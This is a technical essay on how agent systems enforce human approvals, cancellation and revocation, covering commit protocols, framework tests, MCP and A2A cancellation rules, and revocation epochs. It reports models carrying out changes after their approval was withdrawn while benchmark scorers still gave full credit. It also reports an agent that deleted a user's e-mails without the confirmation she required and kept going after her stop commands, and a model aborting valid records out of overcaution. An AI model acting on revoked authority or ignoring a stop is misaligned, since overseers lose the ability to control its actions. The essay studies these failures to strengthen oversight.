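1. Line up the possible starting situations so that each differs from the next in one process's vote. If every one had a fixed outcome, a situation bound to commit would somewhere sit beside one bound to abort.
2. Suppose the process whose vote differs stops before it sends anything. The others can't distinguish the two situations and must decide the same way in both, which is a contradiction. At least one starting situation must therefore leave both outcomes open.
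3. From any undecided situation, and for any message waiting for delivery, some order of events delivers that message and still leaves both outcomes open.
4. Repeating the third step delivers every message, but no decision ever comes.

Every commit protocol of this kind therefore has what Fischer and colleagues call a "window of vulnerability", during which one delayed process can make all the others wait.

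Under FLP, a protocol can still guarantee that the refund never counts as both paid and withdrawn. Waiting need not be common either, since the endless run needs an unlucky order of events at every stage. Fischer and colleagues suggest either making more realistic assumptions about timing or weakening the requirement, for example to a decision with probability 1. A shop that assumes messages usually arrive within a second can have a protocol that is always consistent and nearly always prompt, but no protocol can guarantee the manager an answer by a fixed time whatever happens.

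### Paxos Commit

Two-phase commit can stop if a single machine, the coordinator, fails. Gray and Lamport avoid this by storing the votes on 2F + 1 machines called acceptors. The protocol can continue as long as F + 1 of them work, so with three acceptors it can tolerate the failure of any one.

1. Each service sends its vote, "prepared" or "aborted", to the acceptors.
2. Each acceptor writes the votes to disk and reports them to a leader.
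3. When a majority of acceptors has stored "prepared" for every service, the refund is committed, and the leader tells the services.

If the leader crashes, another machine takes over with a higher ballot number and reads the stored state of a majority of the acceptors. Those acceptors then ignore messages with lower numbers, much as a receiving service rejects an old fencing token. If the acceptors may already have chosen "prepared" for the payment service, the new leader must keep that vote. It can propose "aborted" only for a service whose vote is still open. Two machines acting as leader at the same time can delay the decision but can't produce conflicting decisions.

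By Gray and Lamport's formulas, Paxos Commit with two services and three acceptors takes eight messages, five message delays and four disk writes, compared with five, four and three for two-phase commit. With a single acceptor, Paxos Commit becomes two-phase commit. With three, the loss of one coordinator no longer holds up the decision, but an unreliable network still can, because the FLP impossibility result still applies.

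In Spanner's two-phase commit, each participant is a group of replicas that acts as one highly available service, according to *The Computer System Trail* (2026).

### Why outside services rarely take part

To join either protocol, a payment provider would have to offer a "prepare" call, hold the money until the shop's coordinator sends a decision, however long that takes, and then carry out the decision. A provider with thousands of customers has little reason to let a crash at one of them lock its accounts. Some services offer something similar, such as a card hold that a merchant can later capture or cancel. But a card hold eventually expires without a decision from the merchant, which neither protocol allows once a participant has prepared.

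Other actions have no prepared state. A mail server can't deliver an e-mail provisionally and take it back if the approval service votes no.

The shop must then use something weaker. A **single-use reservation** transfers limited authority to the receiving service in advance. In Santos-Grueiro's version, the receiving service accepts an expiring, single-use grant as it acts. The grant names the version of the record to be changed, and it can still work after a withdrawal until it expires. The approval service checks prerequisites and the route only when it issues the grant, so cancelling the run afterwards doesn't cancel the grant either.

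Santos-Grueiro sent 300 requests through separate approval and ticket services. When the approval was withdrawn after an early check had passed, a version check, a second check by the client and a second check of both services all let the update through. The reservation stopped it every time because the approval service refused to issue the permit. In all these runs, the withdrawal came before the permit, so they don't test what happens when an approval is withdrawn while a permit is outstanding.

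Reservations also fail when many sessions compete for one record. When sixteen workers updated the same ticket, only one request in sixteen succeeded, even with longer expiry times, because the first write changed the ticket's version and the other permits were tied to the old one.

An **outbox** helps when the outside service can't check permits. The shop's database marks the approval as used and, in the same transaction, adds a row with the instruction "refund $500 on order 1187". A separate process reads the row and keeps calling the payment provider until it gets an answer. He and Yu (2026), in *When AI Agents Commit*, point out that this process may deliver the request more than once, so the provider still has to recognise duplicates, for instance by an idempotency key. They also note that the shop's transaction covers only the row, not the remote payment.

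An outbox can leave a long gap between using the approval and paying the refund. If the provider is down for three hours, the manager may withdraw her approval while the row is still waiting. The shop can handle this with one more compare-and-set. The delivery process changes the row from "waiting" to "sending" before its first attempt, and a withdrawal changes it from "waiting" to "cancelled". After the first attempt, the shop cannot safely promise her that the refund will not happen.

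**Compensation** means trying to reverse an effect after it has happened, rather than preventing it. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described the approach in 1987 under the name sagas. In a saga, a long process is split into separate transactions, and each has a second transaction that makes up for it. If the manager stops a case after the agent has reserved a replacement machine and paid the refund, the shop releases the machine and charges the customer again, though the charge may fail. The shop can't recall an e-mail and can only send a correction, which the customer may read after the original or never.

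| Method | What the receiving service must support | Effect of a withdrawal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-phase commit | Prepare, hold, and obey a coordinator | Comes first, or waits for the outcome | Locks may last until a failed machine recovers |
| Reservation | Check the permit and use it up with the effect | Can't stop a permit already issued | Permits expire or name an old version |
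| Outbox | Recognise repeated requests | Works until the first delivery attempt | Payment may come long after the check |
| Compensation | An action that reverses the effect | Comes after the effect | Some effects have no reverse |

For the $500 refund through an outside provider, an outbox with an idempotency key is probably the best of these options. A reservation is better when the shop controls the receiving service, as it does for deployments. Compensation suits a cancelled stock order, but a shop that relies on it for messages effectively has no gate on them.

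### Failures in released products

Santos-Grueiro collected 17 published security advisories from three agent products in which the product did something that the approval didn't cover. The vendors have fixed all of them. They fall into two types:

- In twelve, nothing had changed in the meantime. The approval simply covered less than the product did. For example, a person approved the command on the screen while the product ran it with extra arguments, or an approval for one folder or machine applied to another.
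- In five, the approval survived a change. For example, a script had new contents by the time it ran, or a queued action went ahead after an administrator had tightened the policy.

Thirteen of the 17 cases concern one product, so they are weak evidence about agents in general. But checking only whether an approval is still in effect would miss most of them. The service must also compare the approval with everything it is about to do, including details that the approval page left out.

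LangChain's approval middleware matches approvals to waiting calls, then runs the calls without rechecking the approval or the data. In 23 runs, Santos-Grueiro changed the approval or the data while the run was paused. All 28 writes that the reviewer had approved went through without valid authority. In matching runs, a CommitGate check added just before the tool ran refused all 28. The model couldn't have prevented the unauthorized writes because it had no turn between the change and the write.

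An approval can also become invalid without any outside change. All five models that Santos-Grueiro tested put two writes to the same ticket in one message, and both writes were approved at version 7. The first write moved the ticket to version 8, which invalidated the second write's approval, but LangChain carried out the second write anyway. Whether this counts as a mistake depends on the shop's rule, since a manager who saw both edits together may well have meant to approve the pair. Approving the pair as a single action would avoid the problem.

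### Full marks for an unauthorised change

An agent's task score may not show that it acted after its approval was revoked. Santos-Grueiro added a revocable approval to three customer-service tasks from τ-bench and revoked it immediately before the agent's first change. Gemma 4, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each made the unauthorised change in all three tasks. The benchmark's scorer gave full credit every time, because it compares only the final database with the expected one. The small model Qwen2.5 rarely finished a task, but it also got full credit for one unauthorised change.

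When the receiving service checked the approval, no change went through after its approval had been withdrawn. When the withdrawal instead appeared in the reply to a status query, every model that received it did not change the data.

### What models do when an approval changes

A larger experiment tested how much it helps to give the model the news. A LangGraph agent worked on 18 tasks under a prompt that allowed changes only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the approval or one of the conditions changed. The model received no signal, received a factual notice, or had a tool for looking up the current status. The table counts the tasks completed through an unauthorised change when nothing in the service blocked it:

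| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool | Looked up the status after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 | 6 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 | 34 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 | 13 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 | 12 of 36 |

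Fable's totals are smaller because Anthropic's interface blocked some requests as possible cyberattacks, more often on some tasks than on others.

The first column makes the models look worse than they should, because in 22 of the 36 cases without a signal, the model could not have discovered the change, so finishing the task was bound to be unauthorised. In the other 14, an ordinary read would have revealed the change, but GPT still went ahead in 8, Sonnet in 9 and Gemma in 13.

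Notices worked well for the three strongest models. They helped Qwen less, mainly because it often sent the change in the same message as the preparation, before any notice could arrive. The status tool helped only models that used it. GPT nearly always used it, and its unauthorised changes fell from 25 to 2.

Models can also be too cautious. In a separate test, each model saw a record with the result of a validity check and could only commit or abort. GPT aborted all 54 valid records because the test didn't allow its preferred action, which was to check again. It committed only 4 of the 215 records marked invalid, while Qwen committed 207.

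A notice therefore makes a model more likely to stop, and it saves work on an action that would fail anyway. It can't cover a withdrawal that comes after the model's last turn. The check in the receiving service does cover that case, and it let no unauthorised change through in any of these tests. That result was guaranteed because the service and the experiment's scorer applied the same rule, so the tests show that the software worked as intended but not that the rule was right.

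Enforcement also does not determine what the agent does after a refusal. For each model, 42 of the blocked cases had a permitted way forward, such as getting a fresh approval or finishing a missing step. GPT found a permitted way forward in 30 of these 42 cases, Fable in 29, Gemma in 27, Sonnet in 16 and Qwen in 9.

### Publishing code after a withdrawal

Santos-Grueiro also tested longer tasks with OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. The agent fixed a real bug, ran the tests and published the result to production. Its instructions named a separately approved staging area as a fallback. In some runs, the release owner withdrew the production approval after the agent had read it.

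When the release service checked only the state of the code, GPT, Fable and Sonnet published to production in all 12 runs after the approval had been withdrawn. The code passed its tests each time. When the service also checked the approval as it published, it blocked all 12 publications whose approval had been withdrawn and none of the 12 with valid approval. After being refused, the agents published to staging in 11 runs and stopped in one. None of them had looked up the approval's status before the first attempt.

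Qwen and Gemma mostly failed to finish the work, so their runs provide little evidence about approvals. The clean results from the other three models are also partly due to the instructions, which told the agent where to go next. Without that guidance, an agent that is refused may repeat its request or abandon the task.

The protection added little delay. CommitGate took 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds longer than a simpler check of the same facts. A complete change with a reservation took 47 to 57 milliseconds. Moving the approval service and the receiving service onto separate machines added about 3 milliseconds.

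### What else may have to be current

A decision may depend on more than an approval and a version number. He and Yu consider an agent that orders stock after reading the inventory, a supplier's certificate, the spending policy and a manager's approval. The certificate poses the least obvious problem because its issuer can revoke it without changing the file. A fingerprint of the file proves that the agent read those bytes, but not that the certificate still applies. The system has to record separately why the certificate counted as current, and check that too.

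He and Yu offer two rules for deciding whether to commit an action. The strict rule requires that nothing the model was shown has changed. The compatible rule accepts changes if the action is still allowed under all the current values together. In their example, a company with an exposure of 20 and a limit of 100 places an order for 60 units, which fits. He and Yu write that the order could still fit if only the exposure rose to 45, or if only the limit fell to 80. They are right about the limit, since 60 + 20 = 80, but wrong about the exposure, since 60 + 45 = 105, which exceeds the limit of 100.

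The paper's results contain a similar error. In one test, the exposure rises to 45 and the limit falls to 80. One part of the paper correctly says that the order must now fail, but the results list it as correctly accepted, on the grounds that 60 + 45 is at most 80. Either the table misreports the test or the prototype accepted an order well over the limit. A system still has to test the current values together, because two changes that are harmless separately can break a limit in combination. But the paper's claim that its prototype handled all 28 test histories correctly needs this exception.

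He and Yu also differ from Santos-Grueiro on how an outside service should keep a fact valid. In He and Yu's design, the issuer promises to keep the fact unchanged until the transaction is safely stored, and releases it only on proof that the transaction either finished or can never finish, not when a timer expires. A withdrawal has to wait for that release, so there is no period in which a withdrawn approval still works. However, a lost reply can leave the fact frozen indefinitely, much as in two-phase commit.

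The guarantee assumes that every input reaches the model through a trusted component that records it, and that every program that changes the data takes the same locks. In a simulated purchasing system, the checks added 3.22 milliseconds on average. When a fifth of the transactions had changed inputs, the strict rule completed 80.1% of all transactions and the compatible rule 92.8%, though the error above makes the 92.8% figure less certain.

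Shu (2026), in *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents*, tested what happens when the final check covers only some of the facts. When a system authorises an action, it issues a single-use code:

code = MAC_k(action ‖ authorisation state ‖ n)

Here MAC_k is a tamper-proof seal made with a secret key k, and n is a number that works once. The authorisation state includes who is acting, on whose authority, and under which version of the policy. The receiving service works out the current values, compares them with the sealed ones, and uses up n together with the effect. Shu then changed the circumstances of 10,302 proposed actions, which left 4,403 of them invalid:

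| What the final check compares | Invalid actions carried out |
|---|---|
| Nothing; the only check is at authorisation | 100% |
| The exact action | 60.5% |
| The authorisation state | 39.0% |
| Both | 0% |

All four versions carried out the 5,899 actions that were still valid. The perfect score in the last row applies only to the kinds of changes that the code was designed to cover. The full check let through 25% of a wider set of 2,560 attacks written by other researchers. Most of the attacks that got through involved facts that the code left out, such as where a piece of data came from or whether the request had taken another route. Shu also reports a 44.5% failure rate for a reconstruction of Santos-Grueiro's check, but Santos-Grueiro objects that the reconstruction used a different policy and receiving service.

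Comparing more facts can cause a check to refuse valid actions. An earlier version of Shu's check also compared an internal identifier that the authorisation software sometimes regenerated. When the identifier changed, the service refused valid actions even though the person, permission and policy were the same, so Shu removed the identifier from the comparison.

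## Stopping and revoking work already under way

A check at the receiving service covers one action at a time, but a manager who presses "stop" wants to prevent all further actions that rely on a permission she gave earlier, including actions she has never seen. By then the run may have a payment in progress, messages waiting in a queue and work under way at other companies. A "cancelled" status on her screen may mean only that some program received her request.

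### What frameworks do when somebody cancels

Khan's fourth condition rules out any effect after the system reports a cancellation or timeout. Khan tested it by cancelling a run, or letting its deadline pass, while a tool was still working. In the table, "late effect" means the tool's action took effect after the framework reported the stop.

| Framework | Cancelled during a tool on a worker thread | Cancelled during asynchronous code | Deadline passed |
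|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Late effect | Stopped | Late effect |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Late effect | No result | No late effect |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Late effect | Stopped | Late effect |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Late effect | Stopped | Asynchronous tools stopped; timeouts on other tools not allowed |
| CrewAI | Late effect | No result | Timeout reported only after the effect |
| LangGraph.js | Not applicable | Late effect | Late effect |

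Whether a cancellation works depends on how the tool's code waits. A Python coroutine is a function that hands back control whenever it has to wait, and the runtime can cancel it at that point by raising an exception. Many tools use ordinary libraries that block until they get an answer, so the runtime puts them on a separate worker thread. Python has no safe way to stop a thread from outside. Cancelling the run ends the code that was waiting for the thread, but the thread carries on and issues the refund. A developer who switches payment libraries can therefore change whether "stop" works, and the manager would see no difference on her screen.

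The `AbortSignal` that an application uses to cancel a LangGraph.js run reported the cancellation but couldn't interrupt code that was already running. Even asynchronous code continued on Node, the usual server software for JavaScript.

The clean results apply only to coroutines that stop before their commit point. If a coroutine has already sent the refund request and is waiting for the reply, cancelling it ends the wait but doesn't withdraw the request.

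Frameworks handled deadlines less uniformly. LangGraph and Microsoft Agent Framework had no timeout setting for a whole run in the tested releases, so Khan set a deadline in the surrounding program, and in both cases the action still took effect after the timeout. CrewAI kept the caller waiting past the deadline, then reported a timeout for an action that had succeeded. The OpenAI Agents SDK rejects its timeout setting on a synchronous tool, which at least forces the developer to deal with the problem before deployment. LlamaIndex passed the test, although one user has reported a handler that ran to completion after its run was cancelled or timed out.

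The workflow engine Temporal behaves similarly. According to its documentation, it delivers a cancellation only when the running operation sends a heartbeat, a regular signal that it is still working. In Khan's test, an operation without heartbeats completed its effect after the caller had seen the cancellation, while the same operation with heartbeats stopped in time.

Khan ranks these failures as less serious than an action that runs while its approval is pending, because they usually affect only the action in progress. That action can still be large, such as a single tool call that deletes a whole folder.

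### What a cancellation request promises

When a tool runs on another company's server, the agent can only ask the server to stop. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has an extension for tool calls that take too long for a single reply. The server returns a task identifier, and the client checks on the task until it ends. MCP's *Tasks* requires a server to acknowledge a request to cancel, but the server "is not obligated to actually stop the work". The task may still show "working" after the acknowledgement, and it may end as "completed".

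Under an earlier rule in Model Context Protocol's *Class CancelMcpTaskRequestParams*, the server should try to stop the work and must change the status to "cancelled". A server that tried and failed to stop the work would therefore still report it as cancelled. Under the July 2026 version, the server returns only an acknowledgement and handles the cancellation afterwards (Vaswani, 2026, *Handle long-running MCP tool calls with the MCP Tasks extension*).

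The new rule is better for a client that keeps checking, because the status can now show that the work finished anyway. But the specification lets the client delete everything it stores about the task as soon as it has sent the cancellation request. A shop that does this after asking to cancel a refund loses the identifier it needs to look up the outcome.

Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open standard through which one agent hands a whole task to another. When a client asks to cancel a task, the server attempts to do so, "but success is not guaranteed" (A2A Protocol, *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*). The task may already have finished or reached a stage where the server can't cancel it. The client receives the task's updated state but can't see the other agent's tools or plan, because the standard treats that agent as opaque (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*). If that agent has started MCP tasks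 of its own, the client can't see whether those have stopped.

Google Cloud's *Method*, a reference page for Google's A2A interface, says that if an agent supports cancellation, a developer should expect no more updates about a task after cancelling it. This covers only the updates, so the task could still have effects after they end.

These rules are reasonable for a standard because a server can't recall an e-mail it has already handed over, and so can't guarantee a stop. It is a mistake, though, to show the manager "cancelled" when the shop has received only an acknowledgement. "Stop requested" would be accurate until the shop has confirmed the outcome.

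### The Summer Yue incident

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, reported that an agent had deleted e-mails from her inbox even though she had told it to ask for confirmation first. The agent ran on OpenClaw, open-source software she had installed on a Mac mini. Goldman (2026) reports in Fortune's *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that the setup had worked for weeks on a test inbox, and that Yue had to run to the computer to stop the agent on the real one. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes her as saying that she couldn't stop it from her phone, and that it stopped only when she killed all the processes on the machine.

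Yue says the agent lost her instruction during context compaction, in which the software condenses a long conversation to fit the model's limits, but she hadn't explained everything. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had earlier deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find, and thought she might have missed one. Reports differ on the damage. Goldman writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes an attempt to delete e-mails.

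Compaction could explain why the agent didn't ask, but neither it nor any of these reports explains why Yue's repeated commands to stop had no effect. The software may have held her messages until the current step ended, or the model may have received them and continued anyway. Each problem would need a different remedy.

As far as the reports show, Yue's rule about confirmation was only a sentence in the conversation, and no approval gate enforced it. Her commands to stop went to the agent that was deleting the e-mails. Killing the processes worked because it didn't depend on the agent and everything was running on one machine she could reach.

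### Work that has spread to other companies

Suppose the shop's manager authorises its agent to compensate customers for the faulty coffee machines. By 15:00 the work has spread:

- The shop's own queue holds a message that instructs a separate program to refund $500.
- A courier company's agent holds a credential, derived from the manager's permission, with which it can book collections at the shop's expense.
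- The courier's agent has asked a warehouse company to ship a replacement machine.

The manager then discovers that the compensation scheme is too generous and revokes her permission. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, compare the usual ways of confirming that such work has stopped. Applied to the shop, each leaves something out:

| What the shop does | What this establishes | What can still happen |
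|---|---|---|
| Cancels the run and gets an acknowledgement | A program received the request | The queue delivers the refund message |
| Ends the agent's process | That process is no longer running | The queue, courier and warehouse continue |
| Revokes the agent's access token | The issuer no longer accepts that token | The courier uses its own credential |
| Asks each company whether it has finished | Each had no work left when it answered | A message between them arrives afterwards |

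Doing all four still doesn't settle the matter. The courier's request to the warehouse may be on the network when both companies answer:

| Time | Courier | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| 15:00:00 | Sends the shipping request | |
| 15:00:01 | Truthfully reports that it is idle | Truthfully reports that it is idle |
| 15:00:04 | | Receives the request and ships the machine |

Asking again at 15:00:02 would produce the same two answers. As in Li's proof about retries, repeated checks settle nothing unless there is a limit on how long a message can take.

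### Counting the messages as well as the machines

In *Distributed Snapshots* (1985), K. Mani Chandy and Leslie Lamport showed how to record the state of a whole system, including messages in transit, without stopping it. A machine that starts a snapshot records its own state and then sends a special message called a marker on every outgoing connection before it sends anything else. A machine that receives its first marker does the same. Each machine also records, as in transit, any message that arrives on a connection after it has recorded its own state but before the marker arrives on that connection.

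Suppose the courier sends the shipping request and then a marker. Connections must deliver messages in order, so the warehouse receives the request first. If the warehouse hasn't recorded its state, it will record the shipment as work to do. If an earlier marker from the shop has already made it record its state, it records the request as a message in transit. Either way, the snapshot includes the shipment exactly once, so nobody can conclude from it that the work is over.

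Edsger Dijkstra and Carel Scholten solved a related problem in *Termination Detection for Diffusing Computations* (1980): how to detect when work that starts at one machine and spreads to others has finished. Every message needs an acknowledgement, but a machine doesn't acknowledge the message that first gave it work until it is idle and has received acknowledgements for everything it sent. If a shop sends a request to a courier, which then sends one to a warehouse, the courier can't acknowledge the shop's request until the warehouse has acknowledged the courier's. When the shop has all its acknowledgements, no work remains anywhere. However, if the warehouse crashes permanently, the shop waits forever.

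Both methods can establish that a computation has finished, but the manager needs to establish that her old permission can't cause anything more. As Zhu and Wang point out, a company may rightly remain busy with work that somebody else authorised. Every machine may also be idle while a job scheduled for tomorrow, or an unused credential, could still cause an effect.

### Ending one permission everywhere

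Zhu and Wang's protocol therefore tracks permissions. Each one belongs to a numbered period of validity called an epoch, and they write it as

a = ⟨r, e, h⟩

where r identifies the source of the authority, e is the epoch and h is a fingerprint of the exact grant. If the manager's permission belongs to epoch 7, revoking it goes like this:

1. The shop's ledger ends epoch 7 in a single durable write. From then on, nobody can issue, delegate, renew or enlarge authority under it. The same write fixes a list of the services that the work can reach and of the messages in transit between them.
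2. Each receiving service learns of the revocation and installs a fence. After that it refuses every action under epoch 7, much as it would refuse an old fencing token.
3. Each service issues a receipt for every action under epoch 7 that it accepted before its fence and that wasn't already closed when the epoch ended.
4. The services account for each message on the list. A service has accepted it, a fence has refused it, or it has passed a deadline that the service enforces.
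5. Work that has other valid authority switches to it. The rest must end.
6. A verifier checks the services' signed reports against the list and gives an answer.

The order of the first two steps leaves a gap. Suppose the epoch ends at 15:00:00, and the warehouse accepts the shipping request at 15:00:04 and installs its fence at 15:00:05. The shipment goes ahead because the warehouse hadn't yet received the revocation. The protocol doesn't prevent this, but it requires a receipt, so the manager finds out that one machine has left. The warehouse only has to record whether the shipment came before or after its own fence, so the companies don't need to compare clocks.

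For messages, the condition is

messages sent = messages on the list = messages accounted for.

The verifier compares identifiers rather than totals. If one message was lost and another arrived twice, the totals would match even though a refund was unaccounted for. Unlike Chandy and Lamport's markers, identifiers also work on connections that deliver messages out of order, as long as the records have no gaps.

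The list puts a considerable burden on the companies, because the ledger can fix a complete list at 15:00:00 only if it has already recorded every hand-off. The courier would have to register its request before sending it to the warehouse, and it couldn't make new hand-offs under the old permission after the epoch ends.

### Work that has another valid permission

The courier may also be collecting parcels for the shop under a yearly contract. Cancelling everything the courier does would stop collections that the manager never meant to touch. Leaving the courier alone would let it continue under her revoked permission. Zhu and Wang deal with this by recording, for each piece of work, every smallest set of permissions that would be enough to authorise it. Let A be the manager's permission and B the contract:

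| Sets of permissions that are enough | Meaning | After A ends |
|---|---|---|
| {A}, {B} | Either permission is enough | The work can switch to B |
| {A, B} | The work needs both | The work must stop |

In the first case, the system also records which set the work is using. If that set is {A}, the work depends on A until it switches, even if B is available. The switch is one atomic step that checks that B is still valid, repeats the authorisation decision, and keeps the operation exactly the same, with no wider effects. Otherwise a courier could keep using the manager's permission for a $500 collection and just relabel it as contract work.

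### Stopped, not stopped, or cannot be determined

The verifier returns one of three results. "Stopped" (Zhu and Wang's term is *quiescent*) means every service on the list has installed its fence, every message is accounted for, and every action that got in before a fence has a receipt. "Not stopped" means there is evidence that something specific is still open, such as an unanswered message. "Cannot be determined" means evidence is missing or contradictory, for instance because the courier hasn't replied.

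Evidence of unfinished work takes priority over missing evidence. If the refund message is still in the queue and the courier has not replied, the answer is "not stopped". A timeout never changes either of the other answers to "stopped".

The third answer is unavoidable for some services. If the courier offers no way to install a fence, list its unfinished work or confirm a final outcome, the verifier gets the same evidence whether the courier has stopped or will book a collection tomorrow.

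"Stopped" also covers only one permission and the services on the list. It doesn't mean that refunds already paid have been reversed or that the companies are idle.

### Cancellation, a closed epoch and a fence

Zhu and Wang tested the protocol with 17 scripted cases. The most informative ones used the same action and changed only the intervention. A worker process first reported that it had scheduled the action. The test program then ended the epoch, ended it and installed a fence, or did neither. Next, it sent the worker a cancel command, waited for the acknowledgement, and recorded what happened when the worker tried the action anyway.

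| Intervention | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation alone | 2 | Action accepted after the acknowledgement |
| Epoch ended, no fence | 1 | Action accepted |
| Epoch ended and fence installed | 2 | Action refused |
| The same, with a restart or an out-of-date process | 2 | Action refused |

Ending the epoch prevented new permissions, but the worker already had one. Only the fence stopped the action.

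The other ten cases tested the accounting:

- In two, a service was opaque or had no fence, and the answer was "cannot be determined".
- In two, a piece of work or a message was still open, and the answer was "not stopped".
- In one, work switched to a second permission and continued.
- In one, two actions got in before the fence, and the answer became "stopped" only when both had receipts.
- In four, the software correctly handled repeated or invalid requests, such as an attempt to act with only one of two required permissions.

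All 17 outcomes matched what Zhu and Wang had specified. A separately written checker confirmed each one and rejected 44 records that the two had altered to hide an error.

These results show that the software follows its own rules in a few prepared situations. The tests used a local ledger and made no network requests. The "actions" were entries in a file, and the services named in the cases were only labels. The contrast in the table follows from the design, since nothing else in the test could refuse the action. It is unknown how long a revocation would take across real companies, or how often it would end in "cannot be determined".

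The second question probably matters more in practice. The shop can get the answer "stopped" only if the payment provider, courier and warehouse each check the epoch whenever they accept an action, keep a durable record of the order, and sign reports about unfinished work. A cancellation reply under MCP or A2A contains none of this. Zhu and Wang accept such replies only as one piece of evidence, alongside a confirmed final status, a fence and an account of any further tasks. With today's outside providers, the accurate answer would often be "cannot be determined".

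A shop can narrow the gap without other companies' help by sending requests through its own fenced service and keeping its queue behind the same fence. If it has given credentials to another company, a short expiry time limits how long they can be used, as long as that company enforces it and any credentials derived from them expire too.

The list of services is the weakest part of the guarantee. Zhu and Wang's proof assumes that the list covers every route by which the old permission can have an effect. If the agent gave a credential to a company that nobody listed, the verifier may miss that company and report "stopped" while the company keeps working.

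### The stop button in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able, as appropriate and proportionate, to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". The high-risk category includes many systems for hiring, credit scoring and running critical infrastructure, but probably not a shop's refund agent.

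The Act as adopted in 2024 applied this requirement to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date to no later than 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A company can check which date applies to it in the current consolidated text of the Act.

Suppose a hiring agent has queued 200 rejection letters and sent some applicants' names to a background-check company. If a recruiter then presses "stop" and the agent's process ends, it is unclear whether the system has come to a halt, because the article doesn't specify how far the system extends. Ending the process may be enough if the system is only the agent. But if the system includes work the agent has already started, the employer also has to deal with the letters and the background checks, and an acknowledgement from another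 server would be poor evidence that it had done so.

The kind of certificate Zhu and Wang propose would be much better evidence. It could show that no listed service will accept another action under the agent's permission, and it would identify the letters that went out before the fence. It couldn't show that the resulting state is safe. If 120 applicants have received a rejection and the other 80 still appear as "under review", the fence may have left the process in an inconsistent state. The company would have to decide in advance which half-finished actions to complete, block or correct.

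## Where the check should sit and what it costs

A refund passes through several programs between the manager's click and the customer's card, and any of them could check her decision: the agent framework, a workflow engine that runs the agent's steps, a separate gate that every tool call must pass, or the payment service. The table compares these options on Khan's four conditions: no gated action happens during a pause, a rejected action never happens, each action happens at most once, and nothing happens after a reported stop.

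| Place of the check | Pause and rejection | At most once | Nothing after a stop | What the shop must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent framework | Yes, if it also holds back parallel actions | For steps whose results it saved | Only for tools it can interrupt | The scheduler, in every release, and each tool's code |
| Durable-execution engine | Only for actions that the workflow places after the wait | For steps in the journal | Only for tools that respond to cancellation | The engine, its journal and the developers' workflow |
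| Separate gate | Yes | It gives permission once, but the payment service must catch duplicate deliveries | Yes, except for actions already released | The gate, its records, and that every action goes through it |
| Receiving service | Yes | Yes, if it stores the idempotency key together with the effect | Yes, if it also checks whether the run is cancelled | The service and its source of approvals and cancellations |

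The check gets stronger as it moves closer to the payment, because less can happen between the two. It also gets harder to install, since a shop can change its own tools but rarely its payment provider.

### Fixes inside the framework

Framework developers can reasonably say that a sound check doesn't require a separate product. Khan accepts that they could build one in, and some frameworks already meet some of the conditions. Three that Khan tested didn't repeat finished work after a pause, and one of these, LlamaIndex Workflows, also produced no late effect after a deadline.

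According to Santos-Grueiro, the OpenAI Agents SDK improved in a later release, which looks up the decision when it executes a call, using the call's identifier and a fingerprint of its arguments. An approval for a $500 refund therefore shouldn't cover a call for $600. By contrast, the coding agent OpenHands runs every pending action once the user confirms, without looking up the approval again.

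Joshi tested a stop rule inside an agent product. Under the rule, once the product accepts a stop, it starts no tools or model requests, withdraws open approval requests and stops any helper agents. The rule mostly worked, but one stop test failed once in ten grouped runs, and Joshi found no cause. A late click on "Allow" still runs the step if the request is on the screen. Joshi recommends testing a stop at each phase of the agent's work and repeating the test thirty times at the phases most prone to races, because a single successful test can easily miss a race.

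Khan prefers a gate outside the framework because a shop that uses several frameworks would otherwise need a fix in each, and every fix would have to keep working after later updates. But a fix built into a framework reaches all its users with the next release, while each shop has to install and run its own gate. A shop can reasonably use both.

### Temporal on all four conditions

Khan tested the durable-execution engine Temporal on all four conditions:

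| Condition | What happened on Temporal |
|---|---|
| Nothing during a pause | A parallel operation took effect while the workflow's status was "awaiting decision" |
| A rejected action never happens | The rejection came too late for the parallel operation |
| At most once | The operation before the pause took effect once, even after a full replay |
| Nothing after a stop | A cancelled operation without heartbeats finished late; the same operation with heartbeats stopped in time. An operation that passed its deadline also finished late |

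Temporal's journal prevented the repetition, but a record of past actions can't hold back actions that haven't happened yet.

Temporal's developers never suggest in their documentation that waiting in one branch pauses the others, and they describe cancellation as cooperative, so Khan doesn't count these results as a mismatch between promised and actual behaviour. Khan recommends an engine like Temporal for new systems, arguing that replay solves the problem by construction, but the experiment supports this only for repeated work. When Khan added SoundGate to Temporal's operations, SoundGate held the parallel action during the pause and refused it after the rejection.

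### How SoundGate handles the refund

SoundGate is a small program that runs separately from the agent. A wrapper around each tool sends it the name of the run, an idempotency key such as `refund:order-1187`, and whether the action needs approval. The wrapper performs the action only if the gate replies "release". SoundGate checks each request in a fixed order:

1. If somebody has cancelled the run, it refuses the refund.
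2. If it has already released this refund, it refuses the request as a duplicate.
3. If the manager has already rejected the refund, it refuses again.
4. If the refund needs approval, it holds it.
5. Otherwise, it records the release and lets the action go ahead.

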